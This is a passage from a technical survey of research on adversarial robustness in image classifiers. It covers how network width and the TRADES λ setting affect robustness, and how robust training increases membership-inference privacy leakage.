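The raw pixel count overstates d. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for MNIST, which has 784 pixels per picture, and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had 40, nd would be 2 million. The limit for the small network would fall from 20 to about 2, and the law would not constrain the large network. The estimates could also be too low, because data confined to a small region behave as though they had more dimensions. A sphere of radius ½, for example,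 counts as having four times its nominal dimension.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to the 2017 capacity experiment, a comparison they called highly speculative. In that experiment, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. If MNIST has between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the observed range than the tens of thousands given by one parameter per image.

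"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" suggests that good robust networks for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about a billion. That forecast assumes an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. With the published estimate of 40, the law would require only about 560 million parameters, so size would not explain why robust ImageNet networks were still poor.

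Compressing a large network into a small one doesn't get around the law, because the limit for the small network improves by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one. The law doesn't apply if training stops before the loss drops below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cited the success of early stopping in adversarial training as support for this reading.

### Correct and stable pictures

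Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied trained networks in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels the unaltered picture correctly and no allowed alteration changes that label. Natural accuracy measures the first condition. The researchers called the share of pictures that meet the second condition perturbation stability. A network can be stable on a picture it labels wrongly, and one that gives every picture the same label is perfectly stable.

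Their training loss has the corresponding two parts,

natural loss + λ · (increase in loss under attack),

where TRADES uses its divergence term as the second part. Here λ multiplies the robustness term directly, so the recommended setting for TRADES is λ = 6. They trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with widths of 1, 5 and 10 and six values of λ from 6 to 21, three times each. To test them, they ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. The table gives the results, in per cent, for λ = 6 and for the value that gave each width its highest robust accuracy.

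| Width | λ | Natural accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

At λ = 6, natural accuracy rises with width and stability falls. Most of the gain in natural accuracy comes between widths 1 and 5, where robust accuracy rises by 6.6 points despite the drop in stability. Between widths 5 and 10, the two effects roughly cancel. Robust accuracy is 0.27 points lower at width 10, but that is less than the variation between that network's training runs (0.39 points), so it is clearer that robust accuracy stopped rising than that it fell. The drop in stability is small but appears at all six values of λ.

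A larger λ raised stability at every width and lowered natural accuracy. For width 1, the best λ improved robust accuracy by only 0.2 points over the recommended λ = 6. For width 10, the best λ was three times the recommended value and added 2.25 points. That gain exceeds the 0.8-point gap between widths 5 and 10 when each uses its best λ, so comparing widths at one fixed λ can hide the entire benefit of the extra width.

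With the best λ for each network, stability is about 72% at all three widths. The widest network's robust accuracy is 8.4 points higher than the narrowest's because it labels more pictures correctly. The narrowest network can match the widest's stability only by giving up accuracy.

The same pattern appeared in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which corresponds to λ = 1. Stability fell from 66.48% at width 1 to 61.62% at width 10. Raising λ to 2 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78%. Since 2 was the largest value tried, the best λ for that network may be higher.

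Tuning λ still improves accuracy under stronger attacks, but by less. Raising λ from 6 to 18 increased the width-10 network's accuracy by about half a point under the Carlini-Wagner attack and by 1.4 points under AutoAttack's FAB attack. The narrowest network was most accurate at λ = 6 under both attacks.

Wu and colleagues also found that wider networks generally do best with a larger λ on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and in DenseNets, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, though the best values differed. With weight perturbation, a WRN-34-10 did best at λ = 12, but only by 0.3 points over λ = 6, and it did worse at 18 than at 6. The best λ for a given width therefore depends on the training method.

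### Why the gradient can grow with width

To explain the loss of stability, Wu and colleagues used the local Lipschitz constant, the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the picture anywhere within the perturbation limit. An attack can raise the loss by at most ε times this constant, so a small constant keeps the robustness term small.

Their lemma concerns a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m neurons each, in which every neuron receives all outputs of the previous layer. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with the inactive neurons removed. The lemma assumes that the weights start at random values and move very little during training, which suits extremely wide networks. Theorists call this lazy training, or the neural tangent kernel regime. At the random start, the product is at most about √(mH) in size. The small weight changes add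 no more than that, so the gradient at every point within the limit is at most of the order √(mH).

This is only an upper limit. A network ten times as wide could have a gradient about three times as large, but the limit doesn't prove that it will. Measurements suggest that the gradient does grow. During adversarial training with TRADES, Wu and colleagues recorded the largest gradient that the attack met in its ten steps, and it was generally larger in wider residual networks. Ten steps can miss the true maximum, and these networks, unlike those in the lemma, are convolutional and have shortcuts.

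### Width Adjusted Regularization

Trying six values of λ on a WRN-34-10 took 192 hours on a graphics processor. Wu and colleagues wanted to tune λ on a small network and carry the result over. They found that the best λ changes with width, while the ratio of the natural loss to the robustness term at the end of a well-tuned run stays roughly the same. Their method, Width Adjusted Regularization, holds the wide network to this ratio:

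1. Tune λ by hand on a thin network. At width 0.5 this took 18 hours and gave λ = 6, with a final ratio ζ of 30.
2. Start training the wide network with λ = 0.
3. For each batch of pictures, run the attack and compute the natural loss and the robustness term.
4. Update λ to λ + 0.1 · (ζ − natural loss / robustness term), or to 0 if the result is negative.
5. Update the weights using the new λ, and continue with the next batch.

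If the network becomes too sensitive, its robustness term grows, the ratio falls below 30, and λ rises until the ratio recovers. The method ended at λ = 9.12 for width 1, 14.37 for width 5 and 16.43 for width 10, compared with 9, 12 and 18 from manual search. Robust accuracy was within 0.05 points of the manual search result at every width, and the widest network took 50 hours in total, including tuning the thin one.

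Under AutoAttack, a WRN-34-10 trained in this way reached 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. Part of that gain may come from the learning-rate schedule, which Wu and colleagues also changed to reduce overfitting. With extra unlabelled images, a WRN-28-10 reached 60.02% and a WRN-28-20 reached 61.84%, so doubling the width still helped.

### How both results can be true

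Bubeck and Sellke's theorem sets a lower limit on the sensitivity of any function that a network of a given size can represent and that fits the noisy data. That limit falls as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues' lemma sets an upper limit on the sensitivity of the function that training reaches when λ is fixed, and that limit rises with width. Going from width 1 to width 10 lowers the first limit to a tenth and raises the second about threefold. The two results use different norms and different kinds of network, so the limits don't form one numerical range, but they are compatible. A wider network can represent both smoother and steeper functions, and the training method determines which kind it reaches. The results with the best λ fit this account, because the wide network was as stable as the narrow one and much more accurate.

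The two results also measure different things, since the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point in the input space, while perturbation stability is measured over test pictures. The distance within which a label is guaranteed not to change also depends on the network's confidence. It is proportional to the gap between the two highest scores divided by the Lipschitz constant, so stability stays the same if the gap grows as fast as the constant. Still, sensitivity does seem to follow robustness when researchers measure it well. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) compares two estimates of the Lipschitz constant across networks with different numbers of parameters. The estimate based on gradients at actual inputs, which is a lower bound on the constant, agreed well with robust accuracy.

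Bubeck and Sellke left open how a low training loss and a small Lipschitz constant together affect robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved a simple relation for squared error. If an attacker can move each input by a distance r, then

robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√(training loss) + L · r)².

The loss on new data can't be lower than the noise σ². On the training data, an attack of size r can shift the function's output by at most L · r, so a function that fits all its training labels exactly has a squared loss of at most (L · r)² under attack. The gap between the two losses is therefore at least σ² − (L · r)². With σ² = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 if L = 2. If L = 20, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee a gap.

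A smooth function that has fitted the noise always looks more robust on its training data than it really is. Extra parameters make such a function possible, but they can't remove the error caused by the noise. In this respect, the theory agrees with the overfitting seen in wide networks under adversarial training.

### Width under ordinary training

Dividing all of a classifier's scores by ten divides its Lipschitz constant by ten but changes no label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point that gets a different label. Under assumptions like those of Bubeck and Sellke, they proved that this distance is at most about √(p/(nd)) for a classifier that beats the noise level, apart from a term that is small in high dimensions. A large average distance therefore again takes about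 nd parameters. With raw pixels and constants dropped, the bound is 0.05 for the small CIFAR-10 network above and 0.5 for the large one.

They also trained networks of different widths without adversarial training, until each classified at least 99% of its training pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10 they used fully connected networks with up to 2,048 neurons per layer and convolutional networks with widths up to 1,024. The average distance rose with width and then levelled off, the opposite of the trend Wu and colleagues found.

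The difference in training may explain this. Wu and colleagues trained against an attack with a fixed λ, which sets how much accuracy the network gives up for stability. Ordinary training has no such term. The distances that von Berg and colleagues recorded may also be too long. Computing the exact distance is intractable, so they enlarged the perturbation until an attack succeeded, which overestimates the distance whenever the attack misses a smaller alteration that would work. Attacks may miss more often in wide networks, whose gradients Sun and colleagues found to be smaller after ordinary training, so some of the rise could be measurement error. The fully connected networks also classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, far fewer than the networks people use.

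### Depth and starting weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, set out to resolve the conflict between the theorems that favour large networks and those that don't. They measured how much a network's output changes, on average, when its input moves a short way in a random direction. They named this quantity perturbation stability, although a larger value means a less stable network; average sensitivity describes it better. For a fully connected network with d inputs, o outputs and H layers of m neurons, with starting weights drawn by the common He method, they proved that in lazy training the average sensitivity is at most of the order

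√(H³m/d) · e^(−m/H³) + √(o/d)

for each unit of distance moved. The square root in the first term grows with width, while the exponential shrinks. With constants dropped, the first term peaks at m = H³/2, which is 108 neurons per layer for a network of six layers and 500 for one of ten. Beyond the peak it fades away and leaves a value that no longer depends on width. Translated to the same measure, the bound of Wu and colleagues grows without end as √(mH).

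Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST with 11 widths from 16 to 16,384 neurons and depths of 2 to 10 layers. At every depth, sensitivity first rose with width and then fell, so whether width appears to help or hurt depends on the range of widths compared. When the starting weights were so small that they moved a long way during training, the sensitivity of a two-layer network fell with width throughout. The turning point can't settle the dispute about adversarial training, because the experiments used ordinary training and the measure averages over random directions, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one.

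The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. With He's method, the bound grows with depth. With LeCun's older method, which draws weights with half the variance, the bound is multiplied by (1/√2)^(H−2), which makes it 16 times smaller for a ten-layer network. However, the signal also fades by half in each layer, and deep networks of this kind are hard to train.

Bubeck and Sellke's general limit for networks of depth D is √(nd/(Dp)), which taken literally favours using parameters for depth rather than width. They doubted that this advantage is real. It almost disappears if the product of the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch an input stays moderate. That product is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the plain networks they considered.

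Limiting the weights is not enough to make a deep network smooth if it contains batch normalisation layers, as the residual networks used on CIFAR-10 do. These layers rescale each channel by its average and spread over a batch of pictures. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that the Lipschitz constant of a network with such layers can grow exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix can stretch its input. A robustness guarantee computed from the network's worst-case Lipschitz constant may therefore be too weak to be useful.

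### Very wide networks and the time to stop

Noisy labels limit how stable width can make a network that fits them. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) assumes only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. As more points crowd into the region, neighbours with different noisy labels come closer together, and any function that fits them all has to be steep. Its Lipschitz constant, or maximum steepness, must be at least about n^(1/d) for n points in d dimensions, whatever the size of the network. For CIFAR-10 with its raw pixel count, this limit is 1.004, which is harmless. With 40 effective dimensions it would be 1.3, and with 10 it would be about 3. Crowding becomes a serious obstacle only if the number of images is exponentially large in the dimension.

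Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied networks so wide that lazy training describes them, in a fixed number of dimensions and with a growing amount of noisy data. They used ordinary training and measured the worst squared error that an attacker can cause by moving an input a distance of up to r. No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than

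r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

where s is the smoothness of the true function. The first term is the price of the attack, which remains even with unlimited data because the true function itself changes over the distance r. The second is the price of having only n examples.

Hou and colleagues proved that the very wide network reaches this best possible rate if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the error under attack grows without limit as the amount of data increases. This happens even to an estimator constructed so that its ordinary error goes to zero. It fits the noise with spikes so narrow that a random test point almost never lands on one, but an attacker can move the point there. In this setting no smooth function fits all the labels, so extra width cannot produce one, and whether the network is robust depends on when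 training stops.

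## The 2019 experiment that varied size and measured leakage from robust networks

A wide network can fit its attacked training pictures almost perfectly and still mislabel more than half of the attacked test pictures. This gap harms privacy as well as robustness, because anyone who sees how the network handles a picture can better guess whether it was in the training set. Song and colleagues measured this leakage for six kinds of robust training on several datasets. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they also varied the network's width.

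### Guessing membership from an altered picture

Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has the wide design of Mądry and colleagues, with a width of 10 and five residual blocks in each group. They extended the simple confidence-threshold attack by having the attacker first alter the picture with projected gradient descent, within the limit ε used in training. The attacker then applies the threshold to the network's confidence on the altered picture. Inference accuracy in the tables below is the share of correct guesses when half of the candidates are members.

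Adversarial training pushes the network to stay confident everywhere in the box around each training picture. It doesn't do this for test pictures, so altering a picture usually lowers the network's confidence more for non-members than for members. After ordinary training, altering the pictures makes members harder to identify, because it ruins the predictions for both groups.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Natural accuracy | Accuracy on attacked training pictures | Robust accuracy | Inference accuracy, original pictures | Inference accuracy, altered pictures |
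|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% | 50.86% |
| Adversarial | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 74.89% | 75.67% |
| TRADES | 87.99% | 76.06% | 46.50% | 61.18% | 67.08% |
| Distributional | 90.10% | 40.56% | 25.92% | 67.16% | 64.24% |

Distributional training penalises large alterations instead of forbidding them. All the robust accuracies were measured against projected gradient descent alone, so a stronger set of attacks would probably lower them by a few points.

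Most of the leakage from the adversarially trained network follows from its robust generalisation gap. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the network still labels the altered picture correctly flags 96.08% of members and 46.61% of non-members. That is a membership advantage of 49.47%, and 74.7% of the guesses are right. A well-chosen confidence threshold raises the share of correct guesses by only one percentage point.

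TRADES and adversarial training gave almost the same robust accuracy, but the TRADES network fitted far fewer of its attacked training pictures. Its robust accuracy was 29.56 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, compared with 49.47 points for the adversarially trained network. The best inference attack on the TRADES network was also 8.6 points less accurate. The adversarially trained network's closer fit therefore increased its leakage without making it noticeably more robust on new pictures.

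The attack on original pictures was 74.89% accurate, nearly as good as the attack on altered ones. This is surprising because the network's natural accuracy was 99.99% on training pictures and 87.25% on test pictures, a gap that would give an attacker who looks only at labels just 56.4%. Song and colleagues found that test pictures whose predicted label an attacker can change tend to have a high loss even before any alteration, so the robust generalisation gap also shows up in the network's confidence on original pictures.

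The attacker doesn't need to know ε exactly. Against networks trained on faces at 8/255, alterations of 9/255 or 10/255 worked best. Song and colleagues also pushed each CIFAR-10 picture towards each of the nine wrong labels in turn and trained a small neural network on the resulting predictions. This version of the attack beat all the others. Its inference accuracy was 68.88% for cars and 90.57% for cats, so an average over all classes understates the risk for some of them.

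Adversarial training also raised inference accuracy on a dataset of smartphone motion readings from people walking, sitting or lying down, from 55.36% to 60.13%. Song and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network defended by random noise added inside it, and reached 64.43%, compared with 55.85% for an ordinary network. That defence borrows the mathematics of differential privacy, but its noise is meant to hide small changes in the input picture and doesn't hide whether a picture was in the training set.

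### How the training pictures gain influence

Song and colleagues suspected that adversarial training increases each training picture's influence on the trained network. To check, they removed ten CIFAR-10 pictures from the training set, one from each class, retrained the network, and recorded how much its confidence on the removed pictures changed. They did this six times, for 60 pictures in total. The changes were larger for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one.

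This is a crude version of the memorisation score. Each group of pictures had only one retraining, so some of the change comes from the randomness of training, and 60 pictures are a small sample of 50,000. But the result agrees with two experiments that varied the strength of the training.

In one of them, the training program attacked only part of the training set and left the remaining pictures unaltered. With half of the pictures attacked, robust accuracy was 43.23% and the best inference accuracy was 67.20%. With all of them attacked, these rose to 46.61% and 75.67%. Attacking the other half raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points and the attacker's success by 8.5 points.

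In the other, all the pictures were attacked and ε varied:

| ε in training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy on attacked training pictures | Robust accuracy at that ε | Inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 93.74% | 99.99% | 82.20% | 66.54% |
| 4/255 | 91.19% | 99.89% | 70.03% | 72.43% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |

Song and colleagues concluded that more robust models leak more. They counted a network trained at a larger ε as more robust because it can withstand larger alterations. The robust accuracies in the table don't show this robustness directly, since each row uses a different limit. The robust generalisation gap grows from 18 points to 49, and leakage grows with it.

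### The capacity sweep

Song and colleagues varied the width of the CIFAR-10 network for different values of ε and measured leakage by applying the confidence threshold to original pictures. As the network got wider, membership inference accuracy and accuracy on attacked training pictures both rose.

The width needed to fit the training data grew with ε. A width of 2 was enough at 2/255, but at 8/255 the network needed a width of 8, or about 16 times as many parameters. Song and colleagues explained this with "virtual training points". Adversarial training in effect adds to the training set all the altered pictures in the boxes around the originals. A larger ε makes the boxes larger, so the network has more to fit.

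The sweep plots leakage and accuracy on attacked *training* pictures, but not natural or robust accuracy on test pictures. It therefore shows that wider networks classify attacked training pictures more accurately and leak more, but not how much the extra width improved robustness on test pictures.

No published study appears to report natural accuracy, robust accuracy and leakage together over one range of widths. Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy at widths 1, 5 and 10, but not leakage. Carlini and colleagues measured leakage from wide residual networks of several sizes, but not robustness. The closest substitute is to combine the 2019 sweep with the 2017 comparison of a simple and a wide network, which used the same wide design and the same ε. In the 2017 comparison, the wide network's loss on attacked training pictures was about one-fiftieth of the simple network's, but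 its robust accuracy was only 2.1 points higher. If leakage follows the fit to the training pictures, widening that network increased leakage much more than it improved robustness. The simple network had a width of 1, so its leakage should be near the bottom of the range in the sweep, but this is an inference from two separate experiments.

### Networks too small to leak

A membership attack works only if the network behaves differently on training pictures and on new ones. A network that is too small to bend its boundary around individual boxes can learn only patterns that many pictures share, and those patterns apply about equally well to new pictures. In the extreme case, a useless network that gives every picture the same label has a membership advantage of zero.

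Song and colleagues saw this protection when they tested three certified defences. These methods compute a limit that the loss can't exceed anywhere in the box and train the network to lower that limit, rather than searching for a bad alteration. Interval bound propagation, the simplest of the three, replaces every pixel with the range of values it may take and works out the resulting range at each layer. At the output, it assumes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for every other label. If the correct label still has the highest score, no allowed alteration can change the prediction.

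This worst case is usually impossible, because the scores can't all reach their extremes for the same altered picture. Training against it in effect requires the network to handle virtual training points outside the box, which takes even more capacity than adversarial training.

The researchers tried certified defences on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, with ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network had six convolutional layers of 256 or 512 channels. The inference accuracy in the table is the accuracy of the best membership attack on each network.

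| Training on Fashion-MNIST | Natural accuracy, training pictures | Natural accuracy, test pictures | Accuracy on attacked training pictures | Robust accuracy | Inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 92.18% | 4.35% | 4.14% | 57.12% |
| Adversarial | 99.93% | 90.88% | 96.91% | 68.06% | 64.49% |
| Adversarial, regularised | 88.97% | 86.98% | 81.59% | 78.65% | 51.49% |
| Interval bounds | 89.85% | 86.26% | 82.60% | 78.44% | 52.67% |
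| Abstract interpretation | 86.44% | 85.47% | 74.12% | 73.28% | 50.79% |
| Duality | 75.13% | 74.29% | 65.77% | 65.36% | 50.58% |

The three certified networks, in the last three rows, leaked less than the ordinary one. They also fitted their training pictures poorly, with accuracies between 75% and 90%. In their earlier workshop paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Adversarially Robust Deep Learning Models* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal described a provable defence that didn't increase leakage but considerably reduced natural accuracy. They concluded that neither adversarial training nor that defence had achieved privacy, security and accuracy together.

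That pessimism is only partly justified for the network trained with interval bounds. It labels 74.17% of test pictures correctly even in the computed worst case, so its true robust accuracy lies between 74.17% and 78.44%. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy is at most 68.06%. The network trained with interval bounds is therefore certainly more robust at this ε. It also leaks less, but its natural accuracy is 4.6 points lower.

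Song and colleagues looked for cases in which a certified network could fit its data, to show that poor fit explained the low leakage. One was Yale Face, which has 2,414 pictures of 38 people under different lighting, 1,900 of which they used for training. All three certified networks labelled about 99% of the unaltered training pictures correctly and leaked more than the ordinary network. The network trained with interval bounds had an accuracy in the computed worst case of 89.58% on training pictures and 36.77% on test pictures. The best attack on this network, which set a threshold on the worst-case confidence, was right 76.05% of the time, compared with 55.85% for the ordinary network.

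The experiment also varied the size of the Yale Face network trained with interval bounds. Its four blocks had s, 2s, 4s and 8s channels, with s = 8 in the standard version. Worst-case accuracy on the training pictures and leakage both rose with size at first, then fell when the network became very large. The bounds get looser as they pass through a larger network, so beyond some size the network can no longer satisfy them, whatever its capacity.

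On CIFAR-10, leakage rose and then fell as ε increased, as it had with network size. The researchers trained a small residual network with the duality-based defence on a fifth of the training pictures. The best inference accuracy was 71.50% after ordinary training, rose to 78.50% at ε = 0.75/255, and dropped to 72.69% at 1.5/255. Over the same range of ε, worst-case accuracy on the training pictures fell from nearly 100% to 90%, and leakage began to fall once the network had trouble fitting them.

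*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) considers an attacker who tampers with training so that the network memorises extra samples that encode membership. Shrinking the network gave little protection against this attack until the network was too small to be useful. The attack remained highly successful when the network shrank from 36.51 million parameters to 1.47 million. At 0.57 million, the attack's true positive rate fell to 45%, but test error had risen by more than 23%, even without the tampering.

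*Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) studies networks trained long after they fit their data. Many training points then end up exactly on the margin, the smallest score with which the network classifies any training point correctly, and the attack looks for points there. The share of training points on the margin stayed about the same as the hidden layer got wider, so width made no difference to the attack. This fits the idea that size affects leakage mainly by determining whether the network can fit its data, and that extra width beyond that need not add leakage.

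### A worked trade on Fashion-MNIST

The regularised network on Fashion-MNIST shows how a network can trade accuracy, robustness and privacy against one another without changing size. Song and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the network's raw scores on original and attacked pictures, both in their averages and in how they vary together.

With regularisation, natural accuracy (without an attack) on the 10,000 test pictures fell from 90.88% to 86.98%, while robust accuracy (under attack) rose from 68.06% to 78.65%. The best inference accuracy fell from 64.49% to 51.49%, which corresponds to a drop in membership advantage from 28.98% to 2.98%.

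The penalty cut the robust generalisation gap from 28.85 points to 2.94, and in both cases the gap almost exactly matched the membership advantage. Accuracy on attacked test pictures rose, while accuracy on attacked training pictures fell from 96.91% to 81.59%. The network had plenty of capacity but now fitted its data about as loosely as the one trained with interval bounds, and the two were within about a point of each other in natural accuracy, robust accuracy and leakage.

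On Yale Face, the same penalty left natural training accuracy at 99.32%, so the network could still fit nearly every training picture. Robust accuracy rose from 77.63% to 88.52%, but inference accuracy fell only from 68.83% to 63.14%. The membership advantage was still more than twice that of the ordinary network. The robust generalisation gap shrank by only about half, from 21.4 points to 10.7. Membership advantage can exceed the generalisation gap because the network may label members and non-members equally well but be more confident about the members.

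Song and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which does not reduce accuracy. It divides all of the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This lowers the confidence but leaves the order of the labels unchanged, and it made the threshold attacks less successful. Temperature scaling does not help against an attacker who looks only at whether the network labels an altered picture correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, such an attacker would still be right 64.4% of the time against the adversarially trained network, provided they can compute the alterations. Unlike the regulariser, temperature scaling hides the evidence that threshold attacks use without reducing the difference that produces it.

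### Does robustness have to cost privacy?

Song and colleagues left this question open. All six robust training methods had increased leakage on at least one dataset, but the researchers saw no direct conflict between robustness and privacy, since the regulariser had improved both. They also suggested that limiting how much each pixel can change might be the wrong way to define a small alteration, which could partly explain why robustness carries over so badly to new pictures.

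Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, looked for conditions under which robust training leaks less than ordinary training. He used an artificial problem with two classes, whose records have features that average +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with a spread of σ. A linear classifier trains on n records, and the gap between its test loss and its training loss measures leakage. If the attack is weaker than the difference between each class average and zero (ε < μ), robust training has the larger gap whenever

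n > σ²/(2με) · ln( (μ + ε)/(μ − ε) ).

With μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 1.1, so two records are enough for robust training to leak more than ordinary training. A classifier overfits when chance variation in the training records determines its weights. Under ordinary training, this happens only if chance moves a feature's average all the way from μ to zero. Under robust training, the attack moves the average part of the way, so a smaller chance shift is enough.

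If ε = 2μ, robust training has the smaller gap for every n. But an attack that strong can move a typical record of one class to the average of the other, and Hayes acknowledged that an ideal classifier should then change its answer. Also, once ε exceeds a feature's average in the training data, the loss under attack is lowest when that feature's weight is zero, so a fully optimised classifier would ignore most of its features. In theory, the lower leakage therefore looks like another case of protection by underfitting, although Hayes reported that test errors vanished in his simulations even at large ε, which doesn't fit this explanation.

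His experiments on CIFAR-10 used an 18-layer residual network and ε = 8/255. With training sets of 200 to 500 pictures, the robust networks resisted membership inference better than the ordinary ones. Leakage fell for both kinds of network as the training sets grew, but it fell faster for the ordinary networks, and with the full dataset the robust networks leaked more. The result disproves the claim that robustness always reduces privacy, but it doesn't offer much help to anyone who wants an accurate network, because the robust networks had the advantage only when trained on at most 1% of CIFAR-10.

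A theoretical argument for the conflict came from He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*. They compared the largest gradient that any single record can produce, with respect to the network's parameters, under adversarial and under ordinary training. They called the ratio of the two the robustified intensity, I, and proved that each training step satisfies differential privacy with a budget of

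2 · L · I / (N · b),

where L is the largest gradient under ordinary training, N the number of training records and b the spread of the random noise in the gradients. Over a whole training run, and apart from a small remainder, the privacy budget under adversarial training is I times the budget under ordinary training. The intensity rises with ε and with robust accuracy, so the guarantee gets weaker as the network gets more robust.

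The budget is an upper limit on leakage, so a higher budget doesn't prove that more leaks out. The number of parameters doesn't appear in it, so in this theory size can affect privacy only by changing the gradients. The argument assumes that the gradient noise follows a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve. He and colleagues supported this with histograms of ten million noise values, but the noise comes from the random choice of training batches and isn't added on purpose. A differential privacy guarantee has to hold even for the most unusual record, and a histogram can't show that. Their stronger evidence is that inference accuracy rose with the intensity on wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

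All of these experiments scored the attacker by average accuracy, which is a poor measure of how many members an attacker can identify with confidence. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the guesses of the 2019 confidence threshold on CIFAR-100 with memorisation scores from 4,000 trained networks. The more strongly networks memorised a member, the less likely the threshold was to identify it, which is a worse defect than the use of average accuracy. Networks have low confidence on unusual pictures even after training on them, so the threshold misses the members most at risk.

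Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the likelihood-ratio attack. They trained 128 networks of 18 layers with each training method, each network on a random half of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Natural accuracy, training pictures | Natural accuracy, test pictures | Robust accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 8.20% |
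| Adversarial | 99.2% | 82.2% | 38.8% | 23.78% |
| TRADES | 96.2% | 80.0% | 45.2% | 17.88% |
| Adversarial, weight perturbation | 93.2% | 82.6% | 45.9% | 10.58% |
| TRADES, weight perturbation | 91.9% | 80.5% | 48.8% | 12.43% |

The main finding of 2019 still held under the better attack. Adversarial training nearly tripled the share of members that the attacker found, and on CIFAR-100 it doubled the share, from 34.17% to 68.63%. Li and colleagues traced the increase to pictures that ordinary networks hardly memorise but that adversarially trained networks also depend on. Pictures that ordinary networks already memorise strongly were about as exposed as before.

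Adding weight perturbation to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by seven points and cut the share of members found by more than half, so more robust networks don't necessarily leak more. Natural accuracy on the training pictures predicts leakage better than robust accuracy does. On CIFAR-100 the four robust networks rank in the same order by natural training accuracy and by leakage. On CIFAR-10 only the two networks with weight perturbation are out of order, by less than the variation between runs. The rule that better-fitted boxes leak more therefore still holds under the stronger attack. On SVHN, however, weight perturbation reduced leakage but also lowered robust accuracy, from 45.2% to 43.7%, so it doesn't always improve both.

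Li and colleagues also found that the gap between training and test accuracy predicts leakage much less well than earlier work had suggested. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained with different image distortions, the gap's correlation with leakage was 0.708 when leakage was measured with a confidence threshold and 0.221 when it was measured with the likelihood-ratio attack. Those networks had no adversarial training and the gap was measured on unaltered pictures, so the result doesn't establish how well the robust generalisation gap predicts leakage.

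The absolute figures may overstate leakage from networks in practical use, because the only standard measures Li and colleagues took against overfitting were random cropping and flipping, and stronger measures weaken the likelihood-ratio attack. Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the records the attack flags at extremely low false positive rates vary considerably between runs, although the ranking of records by risk is more stable.

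The trade-off can also appear when an organisation releases several models. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, studied collections of models that are almost as good as the best one available. Most of their work used small decision trees, which classify a record through a series of yes-or-no questions. They proved that the information a single tree carries about its training data is at most of the order of

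number of leaves × log(number of features),

where the leaves are the end points at which the tree gives its answer. The limit is lower for smaller trees, but a single small tree is easy to fool. A collection allows its owner to switch to a different tree once someone has found a way to fool the one in use.

This works best if the trees disagree with one another, but disagreement also helps an attacker. Hsu and colleagues trained collections of trees on 100 records and used an attack that reconstructs the training data from the trees. The reconstruction became more accurate as they released more trees, especially when they chose trees that differed strongly. The best accuracy under attack also rose with the number of trees released. A test with small neural networks showed a similar trade-off.

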